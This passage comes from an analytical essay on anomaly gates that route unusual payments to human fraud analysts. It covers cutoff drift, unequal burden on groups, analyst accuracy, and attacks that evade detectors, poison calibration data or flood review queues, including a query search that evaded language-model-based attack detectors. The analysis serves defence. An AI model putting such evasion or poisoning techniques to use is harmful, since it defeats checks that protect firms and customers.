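| 99.5% | 0.57% | 57% |

The share of attacks withheld depended heavily on the type of attack. When the researchers reduced the attacks to a quarter of their original strength, the 99th percentile cutoff still withheld 87% of attacks that flood a network with traffic, but only 2.7% of the camera attacks. A second dataset was recorded from real devices but had only three usable features. On that dataset, an isolation forest with the same kind of cutoff withheld fewer than 4 in 10,000 attacks, while a much simpler score, the largest deviation on any single feature, withheld 70% of them.

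Precision, the share of withheld cases that are attacks, depends on how rare attacks are. Bamashmoos and Khairullah calculate that at the 99th percentile, precision would be 46% if attacks made up 1% of observations and 7.9% if they made up 0.1%. The detector, the cutoff and the share of attacks that are withheld are the same in both cases.

### Fixed and rolling cutoffs

A fixed cutoff stays at the same score until someone recalibrates it, so the share of payments above it changes if ordinary behaviour drifts. Suppose new shopping habits put 3% of legitimate payments above a cutoff that used to withhold 1%. In the invented example, analysts would then have to review 2,994 legitimate payments a day instead of 998. Drift can also lower the scores, so that the gate withholds too few payments and analysts have spare time.

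A rolling cutoff is a percentile of recent scores, so it moves with them. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) applies one to a classifier's fraud score, not an anomaly score, with the aim of flagging 0.15% of legitimate transactions. Over a later test period with 118,108 online purchases, the system flagged 0.167% of legitimate transactions, or 190 false alarms instead of about 171, and caught 28% of the frauds. Bourla does not report how a fixed cutoff with the same target would have performed, so the result shows that a rolling cutoff can stay near its target but not how much it helped.

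Staying near the target also did not make the flags worthwhile. Bourla counts a false alarm as 13 times as costly as a missed fraud, because a wrongly declined customer may leave for good. By this measure the flags cost 5,393 units, compared with 4,064 for flagging nothing. A review costs much less than a wrongful decline, so an anomaly gate might well be worthwhile by the same measure. But the operator has to calculate that separately, because the percentile doesn't account for costs.

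The main weakness of a rolling cutoff is that fraud can move it too, intentionally or not. Labels arrive late, so the operator has to set the cutoff from recent payments of all kinds, including unidentified frauds. Suppose 2,000 attack payments with extreme scores arrive on top of the usual 100,000. A cutoff that withholds the top 1% of the day's payments sends 1,020 to review, so the classifier alone decides at least 980 of the attack payments. If the attack payments all score higher than everything else, they also take up every review, and analysts see none of the odd payments that the gate would normally withhold.

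The table compares the two kinds of cutoff, assuming that the scores of the usual 200 frauds stay the same.

| Day | Reviews with a fixed cutoff | Reviews with a rolling 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,078 | 1,000 |
| 3% of legitimate payments above the fixed cutoff | 3,074 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 extreme attack payments added | 3,078 | 1,020 |

Unlike the fixed cutoff, the rolling cutoff keeps the work within budget, but it hides changes that the fixed cutoff would reveal. A firm could use both, selecting cases with the rolling cutoff and treating the count above the fixed cutoff as an alarm. Harmless drift and the attack give almost the same count, so someone would still have to look at a sample of the payments to find the cause.

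The length of the window also matters. If the firm calculates the cutoff from the previous 30 days, the attack can't affect it on the first day, and all 2,000 fraudulent payments go to review. Once those payments enter the window, they make up only 2,000 of about 3 million, and the gate withholds about 7% fewer ordinary payments than before. However, a 30-day window adapts slowly to harmless drift. After a sudden change in shopping habits, the number of reviews would triple at first and return to normal only once the new payments had replaced the old ones in the window.

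### Who gets withheld

A gate that withholds 1% of legitimate payments overall can withhold a much larger share of some customers' payments. A customer who makes 30 payments a month and has 1% of them withheld can expect about one review every three months. A touring musician who also makes 30 payments a month, but in a different country every few days, might have 20% of them above the cutoff, which means six reviews a month. Features that compare a payment with the customer's own history help once the musician has a long record, but not in the first months.

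Decisions about new customers and members of small groups may also be withheld more often. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) points out that a detector may treat the majority's habits as mainstream behaviour and so flag minorities as outliers more often. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) demonstrated this in *FairOD* with simulated data, starting with two groups of equal size and then shrinking one. As the gap grew, the smaller group's anomaly scores rose and the detector flagged a larger share of its members.

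Detectors can also treat groups unequally for reasons other than group size. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested four detectors on simulated data in which both groups had the same rate of true outliers. They then changed one group's data, for example by removing members or making some features more variable. All four detectors, including an isolation forest, the local outlier factor and an autoencoder, treated the groups unequally under some of these changes. Differences like these between groups can come from bad data, but they can also be real. People with irregular incomes, for instance, may have more variable spending.

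A stricter cutoff affects fewer people but can make the burden more unequal. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher. A cutoff that withholds decisions for 5% of the first group withholds them for 12.6% of the second, or 2.5 times as many. A cutoff that withholds 0.1% in the first group withholds 0.48% in the second, almost five times as many.

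*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) found a much larger effect in census data, using a rule that flags people who match enough attributes of a profile. The rule flagged the most exposed group 4.1 times as often as the least exposed when the threshold was three matches, and 107 times as often when it was seven. The paper did not test anomaly scores or bank customers, but the cause is the same: a small difference between averages becomes a large ratio in the tail.

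A firm's fairness measure can miss that a gate wrongly flags one group far more often than another. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a measure for models that flag people for review. It reports a disparity if the highest and lowest shares of any group wrongly flagged differ by more than a set amount. If that amount is 5 percentage points, a gate that wrongly flags 4% of one group and 0.1% of another passes, although people in the first group are 40 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. For a gate that withholds few payments, the ratio between the shares is more informative than the difference.

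Unequal review can also affect the classifier. Shekhar and colleagues warn that if people use the reviewed cases as training labels, a group that analysts check more often will supply more of the known frauds. A classifier trained on those labels may then treat the group as riskier even if its true fraud rate is the same as other groups'.

Published research from banking seems to offer little evidence about whose decisions an anomaly gate withholds. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines ways to compare error rates between groups, and *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) compares the treatment of online card customers from different continents. Both concern models that predict or act on outcomes, not gates that withhold decisions on unusual cases.

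### One cutoff or one for each segment

An operator can reduce the inequality by setting a separate cutoff for each customer segment, as Bamashmoos and Khairullah did for each device type. Suppose 5,000 of the 99,800 legitimate payments in the invented example come from new customers. If a single cutoff withholds 499 payments from new customers and 499 from established ones, it withholds 10% of new customers' payments and 0.53% of established customers' payments. Using a 99th percentile cutoff in each segment still withholds 998 payments in total, but 50 are from new customers and 948 from established ones.

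Reviewing an equal share of each segment's payments can be a poor use of reviews if fraud rates differ. Suppose 1% of new customers' payments and 0.1% of established customers' payments are fraudulent, and the gate withholds 40% of the fraud in each segment. By the formula for precision, 29% of the withheld cases among new customers are fraudulent, compared with 3.8% among established customers. The firm would find more fraud by moving reviews to new customers, but this would increase the burden on honest new customers. *FAReL* makes the related point that fairness criteria for fraud detection must account for different fraud rates.

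This conflict is arithmetic, so it arises with any detector the firm uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), citing a result by Chouldechova (2017), gives an example of a classifier applied to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 26.7% of the first group's negative cases and 9.3% of the second's. Lowering the threshold for the second group made the rates almost equal, but only by raising that group's rate to 26.9%, which did not help the first group. Segment cutoffs with a fixed total number of reviews at least reduce the burden on the group that had more of it.

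Small segments also bring back the sampling error. If a segment has 500 calibration scores and the cutoff is at the 495th, the true rate averages 1.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. A firm that divides its customers into many small segments may replace a known inequality with random ones. It could merge similar segments or collect calibration data over a longer period, but older data are more likely to be out of date.

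Some segments raise legal problems. A separate cutoff for each ethnic group would require the firm to use ethnicity when it decides on a payment. Shekhar and colleagues call this disparate treatment and note that it is unlawful in many settings. They also observe that equal flag rates do not guarantee equal accuracy, since a detector could flag real frauds in one group and random people in the other. Segments based on account age or merchant type avoid using protected attributes but may correlate with them, since many new customers are young or have recently moved to the country.

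Their own method, FairOD, uses group membership only in training. It adds two penalties to an autoencoder's training objective, one for any correlation between the anomaly score and the group, and one for changing the order of cases within a group. On six datasets, four of them real, the groups' flag rates were close to equal, and the ranking within each group stayed close to that of an ordinary autoencoder. But FairOD was also the fourth detector that Ding and colleagues tested, and it too treated groups unequally under some conditions. A firm using such a detector would therefore still need to measure how often decisions on honest customers are withheld in each group.

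## Manipulated transactions: avoiding the gate, overloading it and corrupting its data

A gate that catches new fraud may soon catch little of it if fraudsters learn of the gate and change their payments. According to Premise 4, they can't do this easily, because a manipulated payment has to get past both the classifier and the gate. Fraudsters can also send so many odd transactions that analysts fall behind, or influence the data that the firm uses to train its models and set its cutoff.

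### What a manipulated payment has to achieve

Suppose a fraudster changes a payment x into x′ so that it goes through without review. If p is the fraud probability and a is the anomaly score, the change is worthwhile when

p(x′) < threshold, a(x′) ≤ cutoff, and gain(x′) − cost(x → x′) > 0.

The gate adds the middle condition, which can conflict with the other two. A payment far from the training data may get a low fraud probability because the classifier extends a trend too far, but that distance can also give it a high anomaly score. If the fraudster moves the payment back among ordinary ones, the classifier has more data there and should be more reliable. Ordinary payments also tend to be small. A thief who can resell goods for 60% of their price gets 540 euros from power tools worth 900 euros, but 54 euros from a 90-euro purchase that resembles the cardholder's usual spending. In that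 case the gate has prevented most of the loss without withholding any decisions, unless the thief repeats the small purchase many times.

The conditions don't always conflict. A thief who buys groceries at the cardholder's usual shop can pass both models. In that case, premise 4 depends on how much money the thief can make from such purchases.

The gate's value also depends on what the fraudsters know. In the invented example, the classifier declines 150 of 200 frauds, and 80 of the 200 score above the gate's cutoff. If the fraudsters learn to fool the classifier completely without changing their anomaly scores, it would approve all 200. A gate on would-be approvals then becomes more valuable, because it withholds 80 frauds instead of the 20 it withheld before the attack. But it may withhold none if the fraudsters are adaptive attackers, who know of the gate and can lower both scores.

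### Which details a payer controls, and at what cost

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks on fraud and credit-risk models, points out that attackers control only some of a model's inputs. A borrower can influence the stated income and the loan's amount, purpose and term, but can't edit credit-bureau records or the lender's internal risk scores. A card payer chooses the amount, the merchant and the email address. The firm computes other features, such as average spending over the past week, which a payer can change only by making more payments.

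Early research on manipulated inputs dealt mostly with images and limited the size of the change so that a person would not notice it. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that for data such as payments the limit should reflect what each change costs the attacker and what the attack earns. A new email address costs almost nothing, but it can replace one category with another, which is a large change to a model's input. Making an account two years older changes one number slightly, but the fraudster has to wait two years or obtain someone else's account.

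An anomaly score makes payments harder to pass the further they are from ordinary ones. Like a limit on the size of a change, it doesn't account for how much the unusual details cost to alter. If the score depends mostly on email domains and browser settings, a fraudster can lower it cheaply.

### A gate tested against attacks that ignored it

Saha, Pervaiz and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection*, put an autoencoder in front of a network traffic classifier. The system rejects any input whose reconstruction error exceeds the 99.5th percentile and lets the classifier decide the rest. This is very close to an anomaly gate on every transaction, except that no person reviews the rejected inputs. The researchers also used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from manipulated inputs with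 their correct labels.

They tested two standard attacks that assume full access to the classifier. Both use its gradient, which shows how a small change to each feature would affect the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method changes the input in one step, and projected gradient descent takes a series of smaller steps within a fixed limit.

| System | Clean data | One-step attack | Repeated steps |
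|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder and adversarially trained classifier | 97.88% | 84.92% | 81.75% |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 95.12% | 75.31% | 71.87% |
| Random forest | 92.13% | 65.42% | 61.85% |

The combined system was the most accurate under both attacks, but these results don't show what the gate contributed. The attacks were optimized only to increase the classifier's error, not to keep the reconstruction error low. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed parts of the system to measure their effect, but never the detector. They also define a detection rate for manipulated inputs but don't report it. The whole advantage could therefore come from adversarial training.

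The classifier receives the autoencoder's cleaned-up version of each input, so a weakness in the autoencoder can also affect the classifier. The cutoff comes from the reconstruction errors of the training data, which usually makes it too low. The paper doesn't explain how its accuracy figures count rejected inputs.

Some manipulated inputs got past the detector, even though the attacks were not designed to evade it. Saha and colleagues found that very small changes could push an input across the classifier's decision boundary without raising the reconstruction error much. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could target the classifier and the detector at once, but leave that test to future work.

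### Attacks that stay close to ordinary records

*Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model* (Sardar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks designed to look ordinary, using census and hospital records rather than payments. In the main comparison, a language model read each census record as text and predicted whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. An isolation forest then scored how unusual the model's internal representation of the record was.

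The attacker could see the model's confidence and replace values in fields such as marital status or country of birth. In two of the attacks, the altered record also had to be plausible according to public statistics. The researchers set the limit so that 99% of genuine records would pass, so the attacker was in effect applying a 99th percentile gate before submitting anything. In one of these attacks, the attacker chose fields at random from those considered irrelevant to the prediction. In the other, the attacker was better informed and started with the fields the model relied on too heavily.

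The researchers compared the isolation forest with three other detectors. The first was an attention check, which measured whether the model was giving relevant and irrelevant fields their usual weight. The second combined the forest and the attention check into one score, and the third was a classifier trained to recognise the standard attack. The table shows the ROC-AUC of each detector.

| Attack | Isolation forest | Attention check | Combined score | Trained detector |
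|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack with repeated gradient steps | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Attack that sees only the model's decisions | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Random replacements | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Plausible replacements | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Plausible replacements, better informed | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

The isolation forest detected the standard attack very well but the plausible attacks poorly. Its ROC-AUC of 0.65 on the plausible attacks means that the manipulated record gets the lower anomaly score in about one of every three pairs of manipulated and genuine records. The figure covers all cutoffs, so it doesn't show how many manipulated records a gate at the 99th percentile would withhold. The trained detector did even worse on the plausible attacks, so labelled examples of one attack were little help against another.

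Still, the forest restricted attackers, who had to give up some successful manipulations to avoid it. When the researchers dropped the plausibility requirement, more attacks fooled the model, but the forest caught almost all of the resulting records. This supports a weak form of premise 4, in which a gate makes attacks harder without stopping them.

The combined score was more robust, but it also fell once the attacker took it into account. When Sardar and colleagues tested an attacker who kept the model's attention pattern close to normal, the attention check fell from 0.78 to 0.55 and the combined score from 0.91 to 0.79. Checking a randomly chosen layer, so that the attacker could not prepare for a particular one, raised the combined score back to 0.86. The forest on its own barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64, but this attack was not designed to fool it.

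Knowledge of ordinary data also helped the attacker. The success rate fell by 6 to 9 percentage points when the attacker estimated plausibility from only 10% of the public data. A fraudster usually knows less about a payment firm's customers than this attacker knew about the population, but may know a great deal about one victim.

### How far the general objection to detectors goes

Detectors can do well against standard attacks and still fail against adaptive ones, which take the detector into account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten methods for detecting manipulated images and defeated all of them with adaptive attacks. Testing against such attacks has since become a basic requirement for these defences.

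Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Applied to payments, the argument starts with a classifier and a gate that are together robust up to some distance d. This means that the system decides a genuine payment correctly, and no change of size d or less can make it decide wrongly, though it may withhold its decision on the changed payment.

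From this system one can build a classifier that never withholds anything:

1. Take any payment z and search all possible payments within distance d/2 of it.
2. Find one that the original system does not withhold, and copy the decision.

Suppose z is a genuine payment that someone has changed by at most d/2. The search finds at least one payment with a decision, because the unchanged original is within d/2 of z. Every payment the search covers is within d of that original, so any decision the system gives must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust up to d/2 without a gate.

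If a gate can reliably detect manipulation, then a classifier could resist manipulation half as large without a gate, which researchers have found very hard to achieve. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, probably because the tests behind those claims were too weak.

Gates can still be useful despite this result. The search in step 1 would take far too long to run, so a gate might protect a firm in practice where no usable classifier can. The definition of robustness also assumes an attacker who can find the best possible change within distance d, whereas a real fraudster may lack the data, the skill or control over the relevant fields. A gate that fails against the best attack might still stop most of the attacks a firm faces. But the firm can't assume this if its only evidence is a test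 in which the attacker ignored the gate.

### Attacks on payment and credit models

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues designed attacks on fraud detection that would also be hard for human reviewers to notice. They assumed that the attacker had the training data but did not know what type of model the firm used. The attacker could build a substitute model, test altered transactions on it and then submit them to the real system. The method could not change fields that the system fills in automatically, and it avoided those that reviewers check most often.

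In their own experiments, the researchers could make every fraud the model had caught look legitimate to it. They changed up to 64% fewer of the fields that reviewers check most often than existing methods did. But when they tried the altered transactions on a deployed production system, only 13.6% succeeded. The study judged how noticeable a change was by which fields it affected, so it doesn't show how many altered payments a reviewer would approve. It does suggest that fraudsters could tailor a payment to reviewers as well as to models, which would weaken premise 5.

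A thief can still profit with a success rate of 13.6%. If each attempt uses up a stolen card that costs 20 euros, the thief needs about 7.4 attempts per success, or 147 euros in cards. If a gate and its analysts stopped half of the payments that now get through, that cost would double to 294 euros. A thief who resells power tools for 540 euros would still make 246 euros per success, down from 393. A thief limited to goods that resell for 54 euros would lose money with or without the gate. The gate is most useful when it both blocks some attempts and forces the rest to be small.

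Two studies from the Politecnico di Milano used real bank data, one on evasion and the other, discussed below, on corrupted training data. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) reports that 60% to 100% of the attacks went undetected, depending on the detector. Knowing more about the system helped attackers little unless they knew everything about it. This suggests that keeping part of a system secret may offer less protection than a firm expects.

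#### How the test affects the result

Zeng and colleagues showed that the number of successful attacks can depend more on how the attacks are tested than on the model. An attack that can change any number often produces an impossible record, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, or a loan whose instalments don't match its interest rate. A payment system would reject such records before they reached any model.

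They compared three tests on the same neural networks. In the first, they ran an unrestricted attack and then discarded the invalid records. In the second, the attack repaired records as it ran to satisfy rules such as the instalment formula. In the third, the attack also could not change fields outside an attacker's control. The table shows the average number of valid records for which the model changed its decision.

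| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, and only fields the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

In the first test, all three models appeared almost immune. On the loan data, which had a test set of about 27,000 loans, the third test found over 700 times as many successful attacks as the first. Freezing fields increased the number of successes on this data, probably because it stopped the attack from breaking other rules. On the online payments, freezing fields removed nearly all successes, which suggests that the model relied mainly on information the attacker could not change. These counts include decisions that changed in either direction, so not every success is a missed fraud.

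The same problem could make an anomaly gate look better than it is. A card that is half Visa and half Mastercard is extremely unusual, so a gate would catch it easily, but so would a simple validity check. A fair test of a gate needs manipulated payments that could exist.

Zeng and colleagues tested a related defence rather than a gate. It pulled any value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit, but gave no reliable protection. Under the third test, Average Precision with this defence fell from 0.412 to 0.367 on the online payments and from 0.501 to 0.326 on the simulated ones, and did not change on the loans. Adversarial training raised it on all three datasets, with the largest gain on the loans, from 0.105 to 0.316.

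The attacks could move each feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations. Such small changes would be unlikely to alter most anomaly scores by much, so a gate should withhold roughly the same frauds as before the attack. This resembles the favourable case in the invented example, where the fraudsters fool the classifier without changing their anomaly scores. A fraudster who can make larger changes to easily altered details doesn't face that limit. The researchers call for tests based on money and the attacker's costs.

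### Repeated attempts and hidden cutoffs

An attacker who doesn't know how a system works may be able to learn by trial and error. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran a search that repeatedly altered a web attack and kept the versions to which the target model gave the lowest attack probabilities. The search used only those probabilities.

The search's success rate differed greatly between models. Against Jev, the search got 43% of 99 attacks below the escalation threshold within 300 queries, and 19% within 100. Against Clef, it succeeded with 26% of 72 attacks within 150 queries. Two weaker models, a smaller version of Clef and a small open language model, missed every attack after a median of seven queries each.

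Jev gives slightly different answers to the same question, so an attacker could not rely on a request that had worked once. When the researchers submitted each of the 43 successful requests five more times, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers, and only 4 got through every time. Clef always gives the same answer, so every request that had passed once continued to pass. Together with the randomly chosen layer in the census study, this suggests that some randomness helps against attackers who have only a few chances, although a fraudster who can easily resubmit a payment could keep trying until it passes.

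Small review budgets helped the attacker. With a 5% budget, Jev escalates requests with fairly low attack probabilities, so the search has to lower the probability a lot. At 0.1%, the threshold is much higher, and the search got below it for all 89 attacks that Jev had originally escalated. With Clef, the search succeeded for 97% of 60 attacks at that budget. A payment firm that can review only a tiny share of transactions may have the same problem, because a fraudster then has to lower the anomaly score only slightly to get below the gate's cutoff. The researchers did not run the search against their anomaly baseline, so the size of this effect for a gate is unknown.

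#### Defences against repeated attempts

Keeping the scores and cutoffs secret is an incomplete defence. A payer normally sees only whether a payment goes through, not its fraud probability or anomaly score, but each outcome still reveals something about the cutoffs. In principle, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate a limit among 1,024 possible amounts if nothing else changes. If the review happens after the payment has gone through, the payer learns less at first, because they can't immediately tell a withheld case from an approved one.

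Rate limits make learning slower and more expensive for fraudsters. In the census study, the better-informed attack needed an average of 182 queries per success and the other plausible attack needed 356, far more than a bank would normally allow on one card. Fraudsters can spread attempts over many cards, so a firm would also need to limit attempts by device, merchant or delivery address. None of these studies tested such limits in a payment system, but the attacks succeeded less often with fewer queries, which suggests that limits would help.

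Another defence is to give the gate different features from the classifier, preferably ones that payers can't control. A fraudster who tunes a payment against the classifier would then learn little about the gate. The web attacks provide indirect evidence for this. Only 5% of the requests that evaded Jev also evaded Clef, and none of those that evaded the open language model evaded Jev or Clef. However, these were different models given the same requests, and an attacker who could query two of them could have searched for requests that evaded both. Using separate features for a classifier and an anomaly gate still needs to be tested directly.

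### Overloading the reviewers

A fraudster can also overload manual review with thousands of harmless but odd payments, so that analysts may not reach the frauds among them. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested this by adding about 3,000 characters of meaningless extra fields to 300 ordinary requests and 704 attacks. They kept the thresholds that had escalated about 5% of ordinary requests before the change.

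| Model | Attacks escalated, original | Attacks escalated, padded | Ordinary requests escalated, original | Ordinary requests escalated, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly baseline | 53% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Clef | 98% | 100% | 4% | 97% |
| Jev | 99% | 99% | 5% | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 93% | 43% | 5% | 50% |
| n-gram model | 58% | 15% | 5% | 0% |

The results for padded attacks support the gate. Padding hid more than half of the attacks from ModernBERT, but the anomaly baseline flagged every padded attack as unusual, so the gate would have held them all for manual review. However, the baseline also escalated every harmless padded request, so anyone could fill the review queue without sending any attacks.

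Suppose reviewers can handle ten requests per second. With Clef, about 200 ordinary requests per second would fill their capacity, but so would about ten padded ones. Refusing all requests of that length would also have blocked 7% of the genuine requests in the original recording.

Payments cost more to send than web requests because each one needs an account and some money, but it doesn't take many to overload the reviewers. In the invented example, a gate applied to every transaction withholds 1,078 payments a day, including 80 frauds. If someone adds 1,000 odd but legitimate payments, and analysts can still check only 1,078 cases chosen at random, they will reach about 42 of the 80 frauds. A rolling cutoff limits the number of reviews, but it lets the added payments displace others from review.

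A fraudster may also deliberately make a single payment look odd, so that a gate on every transaction sends it to an analyst who might approve it. In the invented example, the classifier alone stops 150 frauds. If all 150 had high anomaly scores and analysts wrongly approved 10% of them, 15 would get through. A gate that applies only to transactions the classifier would approve prevents this.

The main defences against overload are limits on how many cases one source can add to the queue and a priority order for the rest. If analysts start with the cases that could cause the largest losses, a thousand unusual payments of one euro each will not delay the review of a 900-euro purchase. To delay that review, the attacker would have to send large payments. Floods of small payments can still delay the review of small frauds, and none of these studies tested priority queues under attack.

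Some evidence supports keeping the gate's model private. From the ordinary requests that resembled attacks, the researchers selected the 51 that Jev escalated. Clef escalated 49% of these, compared with 8% of all the attack-like requests. An attacker could therefore use one public model to find harmless requests that another is likely to escalate, and overload it with them. ModernBERT, which the researchers had trained and an attacker could not query, was not much more likely to escalate the selected requests than attack-like requests in general. It escalated 14% to 33% of the selected requests, depending on which attack family was missing from its training data, compared with 15% to 23% of all the attack-like requests.

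### Corrupting training and calibration data

An attacker who can influence a firm's training data may not need to disguise later frauds. Undetected fraud in that data can lead both models to accept similar payments, and an attacker can put it there on purpose. Researchers call this data poisoning.

*Fraud Detection under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), the second study from Milan, tested poisoning on two real bank datasets. The simulated attacker created frauds that the detector missed, which then entered its training data labelled as legitimate. The attack worked even when the attacker knew very little about the detector. As a defence, the researchers altered legitimate transactions to resemble possible frauds and added them to the training data, labelled as fraud. In the best case, this prevented the whole loss. The study did not test the cutoff of an anomaly gate.

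A percentile cutoff is vulnerable in its own way, because it depends entirely on the few highest scores in the calibration set. Let α be the share of payments the gate should withhold, and let f be the share of the calibration set that an attacker has planted. If all the planted payments have very high scores and f is no greater than α, the gate will withhold only

(α − f) / (1 − f)

of ordinary legitimate payments. With α at 1% and f at 0.5%, this is about 0.5%, so the gate withholds half as many as intended. If f reaches 1%, the planted payments take up all the room above the cutoff, and every ordinary payment falls below it. So does any fraud that scores no higher than the most unusual honest payment.

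With a calibration set of 100,000 payments and a cutoff at the 99th percentile, the attacker would need to plant 1,000 payments to corrupt the cutoff. At the 99.9th percentile, 100 would be enough. A higher cutoff, which a firm with a small review budget needs, is therefore easier to corrupt. Corrupting a nearest-neighbour anomaly model may take even fewer payments, about as many as the neighbours it checks.

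The planted payments can be genuine purchases that the attacker has paid for, so removing known frauds from the calibration set doesn't solve this problem. An analyst who reviews them would be right to approve them. The firm can limit how many payments any one account contributes. If the limit is one payment per account, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to disable the 99th percentile cutoff in this example. The firm can also wait until customers have had time to report fraud before it uses their payments, but this makes the calibration set less current.

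As another safeguard, the firm can keep an older calibration set that it trusts and apply each new cutoff to it before use. If a cutoff meant to withhold 1% of payments would withhold only 0.3% of the trusted set, someone should check whether the payments that raised the cutoff were manipulated, since honest changes in spending can cause the same difference. The studies discussed here did not test these safeguards on an anomaly gate.

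## What manual review adds, and what limits it

According to premise 5, analysts decide withheld cases better than the classifier would, and in time for the decision to matter. The earlier totals for the invented payment firm are based on analysts who never make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the frauds they review, a gate on every transaction stops barely more fraud than the classifier alone.

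### The invented example with fallible analysts

A gate on every transaction sends 80 of the day's 200 frauds to analysts, who stop 64 of them. The classifier declines another 90 that score below the gate's cutoff, for a total of 154, compared with 150 for the classifier alone. If the gate covers only would-be approvals, the classifier keeps all 150 of its declines and the analysts stop 16 of the 20 frauds they receive, for a total of 166.

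Let s be the share of withheld frauds that analysts recognise. A gate on every transaction stops more fraud than the classifier alone when

90 + 80s > 150, or s > 0.75.

The classifier would have declined 60 of the 80 withheld frauds, so analysts must recognise more than 75% of them to improve on the classifier. A better anomaly score lowers this threshold. For example, if the classifier would miss 40 of the 80, the threshold would be 50%. A gate that withholds only would-be approvals has no such threshold, because 150 + 20s is never less than 150.

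A gate on every transaction could still be worthwhile if it prevented the classifier from wrongly declining honest customers. The example assumes there are no such declines. With s at 0.8, this version lets through 12 frauds a day that the classifier would have stopped. If a missed fraud costs 10 times as much as a wrongful decline, analysts would have to prevent more than 120 wrongful declines a day to outweigh those frauds.

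Analysts also reject some legitimate payments. Suppose they reject 3% of the legitimate payments they review, and that each wrongful rejection costs 1 unit, each missed fraud 10 and each review 0.1.

| | Gate on every transaction | Gate on would-be approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped by the classifier | 90 | 150 |
| Frauds stopped by analysts | 64 | 16 |
| Honest payments rejected by analysts | 30 | 30 |
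| Reviews | 1,078 | 1,018 |
| Saving compared with the classifier alone | −98 | 28 |

Even the better version saves little, and it would cost more than it saved if analysts wrongly rejected more than about 5.8% of the legitimate payments they reviewed.

### Experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments tested the same three professional analysts on real payments from the same online retailer, all with middling fraud scores. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used 1,300 payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 from the transaction data alone, 200 with the classifier's fraud score added, and 900 with the score and an explanation of it. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score and showed whether each raised or lowered it.

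Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, made the test more like the analysts' daily work. Frauds made up 15% of the payments, as in the retailer's real review queue. The test used 500 payments for each type of information, and analysts could escalate a doubtful case to a senior colleague. In the table, "rejected" is the share of honest payments that analysts rejected.

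| What the analysts saw | Recall, 2021 | Rejected, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Recall, 2022 | Rejected, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 36% | 16% | 60 | 49% | 19% | 79 |
| Data and score | 25% | 20% | 45 | 49% | 12% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 |

Showing the score had opposite effects in the two experiments. In 2021, it lowered accuracy from 62% to 51%, about what a coin toss would achieve on a sample that is half fraud. In 2022, it raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, still below the 85% an analyst would have achieved by approving every payment in the sample.

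Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured lost revenue. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value. A wrongful rejection cost 0.8 times the value, because they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. The analysts lost 9.5% of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving everything would have lost about 13% if all the payments had the same value, so the reviews probably reduced losses, before counting the analysts' pay.

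In the second experiment, explanations made analysts slower and feel more confident, but did not significantly improve their decisions. When Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced the real explanations with random or irrelevant ones, confidence fell but performance stayed about the same. An analyst's confidence in an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation improved the decision.

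The time saved by showing the score came mostly from fewer escalations. The 2022 figures add ten minutes for each escalated case, and escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when analysts saw the score. This drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case. Practice may also have helped, because the analysts always worked without the score first.

These experiments are the closest evidence on premise 5, but they do not test it directly. An analyst made the decision in every condition, so the results show how different information affected analysts, not whether analysts beat the classifier on the same payments. The experiments also used only three analysts, all from one retailer, so the results may depend more on those individuals than on the job.

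If analysts at the invented firm had the same 49% recall, a gate on every transaction would stop about 129 frauds, 21 fewer than the classifier alone. A gate only on transactions the classifier would approve would stop about 160. If analysts also wrongly rejected 12% of honest cases, they would turn away about 120 customers a day, and either gate would lose money at the assumed costs. But middling payments are selected because they are hard to judge, and strange payments may be easier.

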